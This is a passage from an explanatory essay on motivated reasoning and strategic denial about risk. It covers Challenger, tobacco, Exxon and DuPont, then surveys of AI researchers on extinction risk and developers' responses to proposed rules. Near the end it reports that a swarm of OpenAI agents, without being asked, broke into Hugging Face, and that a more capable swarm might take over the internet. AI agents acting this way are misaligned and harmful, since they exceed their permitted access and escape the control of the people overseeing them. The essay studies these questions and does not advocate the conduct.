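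NASA later used three decades of flight experience to estimate the risk of the early shuttle flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, puts the risk on the first flight at about 1 in 12. According to *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, which ended with the loss of Challenger. If so, the engineers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about eight and the managers by a factor of about eight thousand.

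Hindsight is a harsh standard, because nobody in 1985 knew everything the two shuttle accidents would reveal. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that a detailed analysis before Challenger's last flight would have understated the true risk by a factor of about five, which implies a fair estimate of around 1 in 60. The engineers were reasonably close to this figure, and a 1983 study based on past failures had produced an estimate of 1 in 35.

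Managers often cited the shuttle's successful flights as evidence of its safety. But if the engineers were right that each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, there was still a 79% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. That record was only about 1.3 times as probable under the managers' estimate, which is far too small a difference to justify a failure rate a thousand times lower.

Feynman left open whether the managers believed their figure or used it to protect NASA's funding. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, by the NASA engineer Jones, gives some support to the second possibility. It recounts that an analysis for the Apollo moon programme gave less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. For the shuttle, a later study found that solid-fuel boosters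 had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the managers had made sincere mistakes. They had followed their own rules and come to accept damage to the rubber seals in the boosters as normal, and some still defended their reasoning after the accident. Deliberate deception is also less plausible because Challenger carried a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe. Managers who privately expected to lose one flight in a hundred would have been taking an extraordinary risk with her life and NASA's reputation.

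The officials' reasoning about the seals shows how sincere people could have reached such a low figure. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eaten into a seal a third of its radius deep, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals should not have burned at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood them. The officials' argument sounded technical enough to satisfy people who wanted to launch, much as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict.

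Feynman found no such decline in standards among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested the programs as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error as serious. The programmers worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so pressure to fly cannot have been enough to cause self-deception. Software test results are also clearer than the evidence from a partly burned seal, so they leave less room for a convenient interpretation.

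### What mortgage managers did with their own money

Managers' own house purchases can be better evidence of what they believe about the housing market than anything they say about it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Many critics later assumed that the people running this business knew house prices would collapse but carried on for the bonuses. If they had known, they should at least have been careful with their own homes.

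In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public property records to trace the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitisation managers, whose names they took from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they did the same for 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property and 400 financial analysts who covered companies outside the housing business.

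Managers who saw the crash coming could have sold their houses and rented. Because moving is expensive and disruptive, the researchers also looked for a weaker sign of awareness, that managers avoided buying second homes or moving to more expensive houses. They found neither sign. Some groups of securitisation managers were particularly keen to buy more property between 2004 and 2006, and the managers' homes performed worse over the decade than those of the comparison groups.

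The managers' house purchases are strong evidence against strategic denial (publicly doubting a risk that one privately believes in), at least among middle managers. Large bonuses could have encouraged them to buy bigger houses despite doubts about prices, but somebody who expected a crash would have had good reason to keep the bonus in the bank until afterwards. The purchases don't show why the managers were so optimistic. People who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in mortgages, and many people outside the industry also bought houses at the peak.

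### Tobacco reviews and tobacco laboratories

Company affiliation predicts published conclusions far more strongly than it predicts answers to anonymous surveys. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking.

| Authors | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Concluded that it is harmful |
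|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry links | 29 | 2 |
| Without such links | 10 | 65 |

The odds of a reassuring conclusion were 29 to 2 among authors with industry links and 10 to 65 among the others, an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, topic, date and peer-review status, the ratio was still 88, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477. The interval is wide because so few linked authors found harm, but even 16 is a very large ratio.

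The reviews all summarised much the same research, so differences in evidence are unlikely to explain why their conclusions differed. A selection effect could explain it, because a tobacco company could get reassuring reviews without changing anybody's mind by paying scientists who already doubted the danger. The table cannot show how many of the 29 believed their conclusion before the industry approached them, or whether all of them believed it afterwards.

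Internal documents, many of which became public through lawsuits, provide better evidence about the companies. Schick and Glantz (2005), in *Philip Morris Toxicological Experiments with Fresh Sidestream Smoke*, analysed unpublished research from a German laboratory that Philip Morris owned. In the 1980s, the laboratory's scientists exposed rats to sidestream smoke, which rises from the burning end of a cigarette and makes up most of the smoke that bystanders breathe. Gram for gram, it was about four times as toxic as the smoke that smokers inhale.

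Tobacco companies' private and public statements about addiction differed in a similar way. In 1963, the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo shows that at least one senior person in the company had accepted the unwelcome conclusion long before the company did so in public. It does not prove that the later testimony was a lie, because the chief executive was a different person testifying three decades later.

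### Exxon's private forecasts

The same question arises about Exxon, whose scientists began studying global warming in the 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, collected the temperature forecasts that its scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with what happened. They used a skill score, which in simplified form is:

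skill = 1 − (error in the forecast rate of warming / actual rate of warming)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and a forecast of no warming scores zero. If the planet warmed by 0.18°C per decade and a scientist had forecast 0.20°C, the error would be 0.02°C and the score about 89%. The company's forecasts averaged 72%, while those NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the company's forecasts were consistent with later temperatures.

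Meanwhile, the company publicly emphasised doubt. In a 1997 speech in Beijing, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, questioned whether the earth was warming and whether fossil fuels were responsible.

Solution aversion changes what people believe, so it should affect private estimates as well as public ones. If Exxon's scientists had doubted global warming because they feared limits on oil, their forecasts should have been lower than those made elsewhere in the same period, but they were not. This comparison matters more here than accuracy, because a biased forecast can turn out right by luck. For example, if every climate model had predicted too much warming, a scientist who biased the results downwards would have looked especially skilful.

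The distortion therefore arose somewhere between the company's scientists and its public statements, which suggests strategic denial. But Raymond, the chief executive, was not one of the scientists, and he may have heard their forecasts and sincerely disbelieved them. If he did so because he disliked what governments would do in response, he was solution-averse, and we could not infer his beliefs from the accuracy of the scientists' forecasts.

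Some evidence suggests that the forecasts reached people with the power to act on them. One of Exxon's scientists briefed its top management committee on the greenhouse effect in 1977, and in 1982 the company circulated a long internal summary among managers. In the 1990s, according to a newspaper investigation published in 2015, engineers planning a gas project off Nova Scotia allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise. The project's owners included Mobil, which later merged with Exxon, and Exxon's Canadian affiliate. This precaution suggests that the engineers took the risk seriously in their own work, although cautious engineers may plan for a rise in sea level that they consider unlikely.

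Exxon's scientists also published in academic journals, so their forecasts were not especially secret. The case for strategic denial therefore rests on the contradiction between what the scientists told the company and what the company told the public. The case would be stronger if someone found a note in which an executive accepted the forecasts and decided to dispute them anyway.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

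The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) comes fairly close to an ideal test of solution aversion, in which a company's dislike of a remedy changes while the evidence stays the same. CFCs were common in spray cans and refrigerators, and DuPont was the world's largest producer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light.

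| Date | Evidence about ozone | DuPont and the market |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory | DuPont calls it unproven, but promises to stop production if reputable evidence shows a health hazard |
| 1978 | | The United States bans most CFC spray cans |
| 1979–84 | The National Academy of Sciences lowers its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to 2–4% | DuPont opposes further limits and winds down its research on substitutes |
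| May 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica | |
| September 1986 | Scientists still disagree about what causes the hole | DuPont supports international limits and expects substitutes within about five years if there is a market for them |
| September 1987 | Research flights over Antarctica link the hole to chlorine from CFCs | Governments agree in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century |
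| 4 March 1988 | | DuPont's chairman tells three senators that the evidence does not justify drastic cuts |
| 15 March 1988 | An international panel reports ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere | |
| 24 March 1988 | | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont came to support regulation partly because it could expect to do well selling substitutes for CFCs. The company's chemists had identified promising substitutes in the 1970s, but customers would not pay several times as much for them while CFCs were legal and cheap. International limits would make CFCs scarce and create a market for the substitutes. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) disputes the popular account that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes before it changed its position.

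DuPont continued to express doubts about the danger publicly after it had accepted limits, which suggests that solution aversion was not the main reason for its doubts. The company began to support limits in 1986, and the Montreal agreement promised it a market for substitutes in 1987. Yet in early March 1988 its chairman was still saying that the science did not justify drastic cuts.

DuPont's view of the danger then changed within three weeks. The substitutes could not have become much more profitable in that time, but the evidence had changed considerably. Earlier findings had concerned a remote region with unusual weather, whereas the panel reported ozone losses over places where many people lived. One of DuPont's own scientists had served on the panel, which probably made its conclusions harder for the company to dismiss. The timing fits a response to the science better than a response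 to the market.

Profit may still have affected how much evidence DuPont needed. If the panel had published the same findings in 1980, when substitutes had no market, DuPont might have looked for faults in them. It had less to lose than a tobacco company, because CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue. All the dates in the table refer to public positions, so a company that had privately accepted the theory years earlier might have made the same announcement in March 1988, once further denial threatened its reputation.

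Private estimates of ozone loss made by DuPont's scientists and managers before and after 1986 would help to separate these explanations. So would a comparison with CFC producers that saw the same evidence but had no prospect of selling substitutes. If those companies needed much stronger evidence than DuPont did before they accepted the danger, aversion to the remedy would be a likely reason.

### The cases that people remember

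These companies and agencies made similar public statements, but the people in them held different beliefs. The mortgage managers apparently trusted the housing market, and NASA's managers may well have trusted the shuttle. But tobacco and oil companies employed scientists who had privately found or accepted what the companies publicly disputed.

One possible reason is the kind of evidence each group had. Laboratory scientists can measure the toxicity of smoke, and Exxon's scientists could run the same climate models as everyone else. But managers of a shuttle or a mortgage business that fails rarely but disastrously can go for years without seeing any clear sign that they are wrong. This fits the prediction that vague evidence leaves more room for self-deception, though the cases are too few, and the industries too different, to establish it.

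None of the cases separates dislike of a remedy from other reasons for wanting a product to be safe. They are also an unrepresentative sample. Historians study Challenger and the tobacco companies because the dangers were real, and lawyers force companies to open their files mostly when somebody has been harmed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 alarms about new products are justified, and that industries dispute 90% of all alarms whether they are justified or not. The industries will be wrong 36 times and right 54 times. Their doubt is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anybody's estimate of the risk. But someone who studies only the real dangers will find 36 examples of misguided denial and may conclude that industry doubt is a sign of danger.

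One alarm that proved exaggerated concerned saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats that had eaten large amounts of it, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. The diet-food industry campaigned against the proposal and ridiculed the size of the doses. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later found that the tumours depended on features of rat urine that humans do not share. In 2000, the government took saccharin off its list of suspected causes of cancer, and Congress repealed the label requirement. The industry obviously had a financial motive to doubt the danger, and it was right that the rats were a poor guide to the risk for humans.

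## Surveys of AI researchers in companies and universities

Nobody can yet check warnings about advanced AI against the outcome, the way toxicologists eventually could with saccharin's danger to humans. It is easier to find out whether AI researchers at companies see less danger than those at universities. American toxicologists in industry were much more doubtful about animal cancer tests than those in universities.

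### Equal medians in the largest comparison

AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report its October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They wrote to every author they could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. They gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the simplest version, they asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

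The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Grace and colleagues also asked everyone to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Long-run effect | Industry median | Academic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 12.75% | 10% |
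| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits but no less worried about catastrophe. Selection effects could easily explain the extra hope, since people excited about AI may be more likely to take industry jobs. The difference in the first row is also fragile. Few people answer 12% or 13%, so the industry median probably fell between clusters of answers at 10% and 15%, where a handful of people could have moved it either way.

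The equal medians are some evidence against a strong effect of employer on researchers' answers. Theories of self-deception predict a lot of distortion in answers about extinction, because the evidence is vague and one researcher's opinion hardly changes what happens.

The two groups' shared estimate could still be wrong. An earlier version of the article, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports that respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years. Less than three years later, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described AI systems answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

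### The next round

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

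Portfolio's account does not separate industry from academia. It says the team thinks researchers at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. The people a strict safety law would affect most are therefore among the hardest for this survey to reach. The earlier comparison has a similar weakness, because "industry" can include researchers at banks and car makers, who would lose little from a law on frontier developers.

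In the new round, AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, and 34% chose a slower pace, 29% the current one and 34% a faster one. If 51% saw a risk of at least 10% and only 34% preferred a slower pace, then at least one in six rejected the most obvious remedy without doubting that the risk was that large.

AI researchers can appear much less worried when a survey asks a different question. Portfolio describes another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Researchers can think a catastrophe has a one in ten chance of happening and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Both surveys' results also depend on who chose to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the project,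 puts the response rate at 4% for the larger survey and 15% for her own 2023 survey.

### What a median can hide

The median rose from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed only a little. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording of the extinction question. The average across wordings, weighted by the number of people who received each version, was about 47%. In the next round, the share was 51%. Because people answer in round numbers, a shift of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from one popular answer to the next.

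The same clustering could hide a difference between industry and academia. In an invented example, 15% of each group answers exactly 5%. In industry, 49% give a lower answer and 36% a higher one, while in academia those figures are reversed. Both medians are 5%, although the share answering above 5% differs by 13 points. Comparing the share of each group that gave at least 10% would be more sensitive.

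A large difference by employer would probably have been visible even in the medians. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction question, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. The medians therefore differed more by place of study than by employer. If one employer group contained more people educated in Asia than the other, that could also complicate the comparison between them.

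### Who answered

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about samples of people who had and had not replied to the 2023 survey. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The $50 reward may have been less tempting to people on industry salaries.

A low response rate distorts the comparison only if the industry researchers who replied had different opinions from those who didn't. Suppose that 40% of academics but only 30% of industry researchers are worried, meaning they put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. Suppose also that 14% of worried industry researchers reply and 9% of unworried ones do, while worried and unworried academics reply at the same rate. Out of 1,000 industry researchers, 42 worried and 63 unworried people would reply. The survey would then find that 40% of each group was worried, and the real gap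 would disappear.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Grace also notes that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People with a special interest in AI risk are therefore unlikely to have produced the overall figure. Grace would have to repeat the check among industry researchers alone to rule out the problem in the comparison by employer.

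Respondents who had thought a lot about AI risk seem to have been more worried about it than the others. If familiarity with the issue had made researchers less worried, the industry could have argued that fear comes from ignorance. Even so, 55% of respondents held a similar view, attributing people's concerns about future AI risks "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

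It is hard to tell how much more, because two tables in the article's appendix contradict each other. In one, 71% of the respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In the other, the median for respondents who had thought more is 5%. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must be above 10% too.

The survey's overall results suggest that the 71% is wrong. It would mean that about 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot gave more than 10%. The table's figure of 34% for the 621 people who had thought little adds about 211, for a total of about 1,000. But only 38% of all 2,704 people in the survey, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. That leaves only about 30 such answers among the other 970 or so people, most of whom had presumably thought a moderate amount. It would be very strange if they were so much less worried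 than both those who had thought little and those who had thought a lot.

The extinction question is more reliable evidence. The median answer was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that the difference may be a selection effect, since worried people have more reason to think about the subject.

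### Fourteen people from industry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly whether experts think the dangers are exaggerated. The 111 respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

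| Statement | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

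The first row fits the idea that people in industry play down the danger, but very few of them took part in the survey. Field reports that 16.3% of respondents were from industry, which would be 18 people out of 111. The averages suggest an even smaller number, because all nine industry averages are possible with 14 people and eight of them are impossible with 18. By the same reasoning, there were only seven safety researchers.

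With 14 people from industry and about 57 academics, the 0.3-point gap in the first row has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.0, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between academics and safety researchers is too large to be easily explained by chance, but selection bias is most obvious there. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom apply for one in AI safety.

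The other rows show no consistent wish to dismiss the danger. People in industry were less confident than academics that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off, and less inclined to think that AGI is too distant to matter. They also agreed least with the statement that safety work wastes time. That statement comes closest to measuring dislike of a remedy, which is where solution aversion starts. But safety research is a mild remedy, and a company can do it without giving up a product. They might have answered differently about a licensing rule that delayed their next release by a year.

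### Doubt from not knowing the arguments

Field suggests that experts may also be doubtful because many have never encountered the main arguments for concern. One such argument depends on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal is. 63% of all respondents and 70% of academics had at most heard of the term, so a company salary is not needed to explain the unfamiliarity.

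Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of other respondents.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, researchers can doubt the danger without a motive. But a correlation of −0.23 is weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The seven safety researchers could account for much of the correlation, because they were both very worried and familiar with the terms. Their familiarity with instrumental convergence might have been two points higher than everyone else's, on a five-point scale where answers typically vary by 1.3 points. The correlation would then be about −0.16 even if familiarity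 made no difference among the other respondents.

Causation could also run the other way, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has little reason to learn the vocabulary of people who disagree. Economists also suppose that people protect comfortable beliefs partly by avoiding information, so unfamiliarity can itself result from motivated reasoning.

Field tried to change respondents' minds with a short passage, randomly assigning them a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that researchers doubt the risk because they don't know the arguments. Just 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes of reading may not make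 up for years of unfamiliarity. A stronger test would teach the arguments properly to researchers in both industry and academia. If ignorance is the main cause of doubt, concern should rise by about the same amount in both groups. If industry researchers learned the arguments equally well but changed their minds less, motive would be a more plausible cause, although a difference in prior beliefs could have the same effect.

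### Who should deal with the risks

AI researchers may find a risk harder to accept if their own employer would have to fix it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of expert opinion on both the risks and the responsibility for them. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think.

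In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. A loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than in the extinction question. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies, such as governments and regulators.

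MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divided responsibility into three components: an obligation to act, the skills and resources to do so, and a role in causing the harm. The first and third could be unwelcome to a developer's staff, but the second is almost flattering. A fair comparison of respondents by employer would therefore treat the components separately.

Developers' employees might rate the risks as highly as other experts do but assign more responsibility to governments, which would be a disagreement about policy. If they instead gave unusually low ratings to the particular risks they expected developers to have to fix, solution aversion would be a more likely explanation. The first round would provide the best evidence, because experts' answers tend to converge once they see each other's.

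### People who join and people who leave

Even a representative survey could miss an effect of the job on people's beliefs. Suppose that 100 researchers join a company and that 40 of them think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, the same share as in universities. After a few years at the company, ten of the 40 have talked themselves into an estimate below 10%. The company then hires 17 worried people for a new safety team. Now 47 of its 117 researchers are worried, which is again about 40%. A survey would find no difference from universities, although a quarter of the worried recruits had changed their minds.

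Some employees of frontier developers are worried about AI. The L.A. Times reported that one Anthropic researcher publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the risk of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

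One of them stayed in the industry out of concern and the other left because of it, so it is hard to predict whether selection makes a company's staff more or less worried overall. The interviews cannot settle this, because Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams were over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

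### Universities are not a neutral comparison

If academics have similar interests to people in industry, comparing the two groups will underestimate the effect of those interests, because a bias that both groups share would not appear as a difference between them. A computer scientist at a university may consult for an AI company or hope to work for one. Academics also benefit when governments and students regard their field as promising, and a strict law could restrict their research too.

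Safety researchers have the opposite interest, because their funding and careers depend partly on the danger being real. Survey organisers may share this interest. The philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey, and the fellowship that supplied most of Field's safety researchers also funded Field's work. Grace replies that money for surveys like hers is easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder. She adds that much of her funding went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias.

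In the courtroom experiments, students who had played judges provided a neutral standard for measuring both sides. It is harder to find people who know a lot about AI and have nothing to gain from either answer. Forecasters who do well in prediction tournaments are one possibility, but they usually know less about the technology.

### Employees and owners

The owner of the battery company both makes its decisions and owns its shares. In a large AI company, the decision-makers and shareholders may be different people. A survey of published researchers reaches few of the executives and investors who decide whether to oppose a law. If AI companies were divided as Exxon was, between scientists who accepted that the danger was real and a chief executive who publicly doubted it, an anonymous survey of their researchers would find a normal level of concern.

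In the toy model of self-deception, either owners or employees could be more biased. A founder stands to lose far more money than an employee from a rule that delays a product, but also far more from misjudging the danger.

Many employees of technology companies own shares, so researchers could study the effect of ownership without access to executives. They could ask people who do similar work at the same company how much of their wealth is in its shares, and then ask them the extinction question. These employees would have the same colleagues and access to much the same evidence, but optimists might have kept more of their shares. To reduce that problem, researchers could compare employees by the number of shares they received when they were hired, which depended partly on the hiring date.

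## What AI developers have said and done about proposed rules

Executives and investors seldom answer surveys, but they publish essays, lobby legislators and fund election campaigns. If they are solution-averse, they should become less convinced that AI is dangerous as strict rules get closer. Other explanations of their behaviour lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen as strict rules draw near |
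|---|---|
| Solution aversion | Belief in the danger falls, in private as well as in public |
| Strategic denial | Public statements become more reassuring, but private belief does not change |
| Preference for cheap remedies | Developers go on accepting the danger and support the rules that cost them least |
| Warnings as marketing | Developers sound more alarmed in public than in private |
| Honest disagreement | Belief changes with the evidence, whatever the rules |

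Strict rules became much more likely in the United States in 2026, when Illinois legislators passed a safety law for the largest developers and members of Congress proposed giving the government power to stop dangerous models.

### Developers and investors who doubt the danger

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is among the best-known sceptics of extinction risk from AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded". LeCun dismissed fears of extinction when he was Meta's chief AI scientist and still does now that he runs his own company, AMI Labs, although his financial stake has changed. Many of the American proposals cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would probably spare a young company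 like his for some time. He would still lose money if fear of AI drove investors away.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI start-ups, thinks the incentives favour alarm. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, he wrote that warnings of extinction owe more to science fiction than to science. He argued that such warnings attract attention and investors, and help large companies burden their competitors with rules. People who win praise for a mild warning may also make a stronger one, then feel obliged to stay consistent. That would be motivated reasoning in the opposite direction from solution aversion. Ng added that motives are hard to guess and that he preferred to argue about a policy's effects. He acknowledged that he sympathises with AI developers and with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

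Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill people, because AI is code that people control. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and would lose sales if AI development slowed. During a phone call with President Trump that he took on stage at a conference, Huang agreed that there had been too much alarmism and said that companies could choose to pace themselves, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, a September 2026 Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2017 that promoting doomsday scenarios was irresponsible.

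All five have a vested interest in AI, but some of them doubted its risks long before strict rules were likely. Ng joked in 2015 that he worried about evil AI no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars. No government was then close to restricting advanced AI, so dislike of an approaching rule cannot have started his doubts or Zuckerberg's. It could have helped sustain those doubts as the technology improved. Their public statements are too crude to show whether it did, because someone who already has "zero concerns" cannot become less worried when a bill appears.

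A politician came closer to the pattern that solution aversion predicts. On 14 September 2026, Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and objected in the same post that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. One post cannot show that his dislike of regulation caused his disbelief, or even that he privately disbelieves the claim.

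### Companies that warn about their own products

Trump was replying to the industry's leaders. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

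Several people still working at the companies agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. His colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up all his shares to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

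Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

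Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the AI industry to slow down and proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also backed Amodei, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research.

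Strict rules were closer than ever, and the people they would restrict became more worried, or at least said so. The simplest version of solution aversion predicts the opposite. But the evidence had changed at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive thought there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and that the summer's events were three times as likely if the danger was real as if it was not. He should have raised his estimate to 25%. If dislike of regulation made him treat the events as only twice as likely, he would have raised it to 18%. An outsider would see his concern grow but could not detect the bias.

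Amodei rejected a pause in 2023. He explains that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so developers would have wasted the extra time. That reason was convenient for his young company, which needed to catch up. But he was arguing against a remedy while already warning of the danger.

### Which rules the companies support

Developers who accept that AI is dangerous may favour the remedies that burden them least. In 2023, The Information reported that an analysis of more than 1,400 submissions to the US government about AI rules had found that companies were pursuing their own interests.

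California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the governor to approve the bill because they thought the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. The governor vetoed it.

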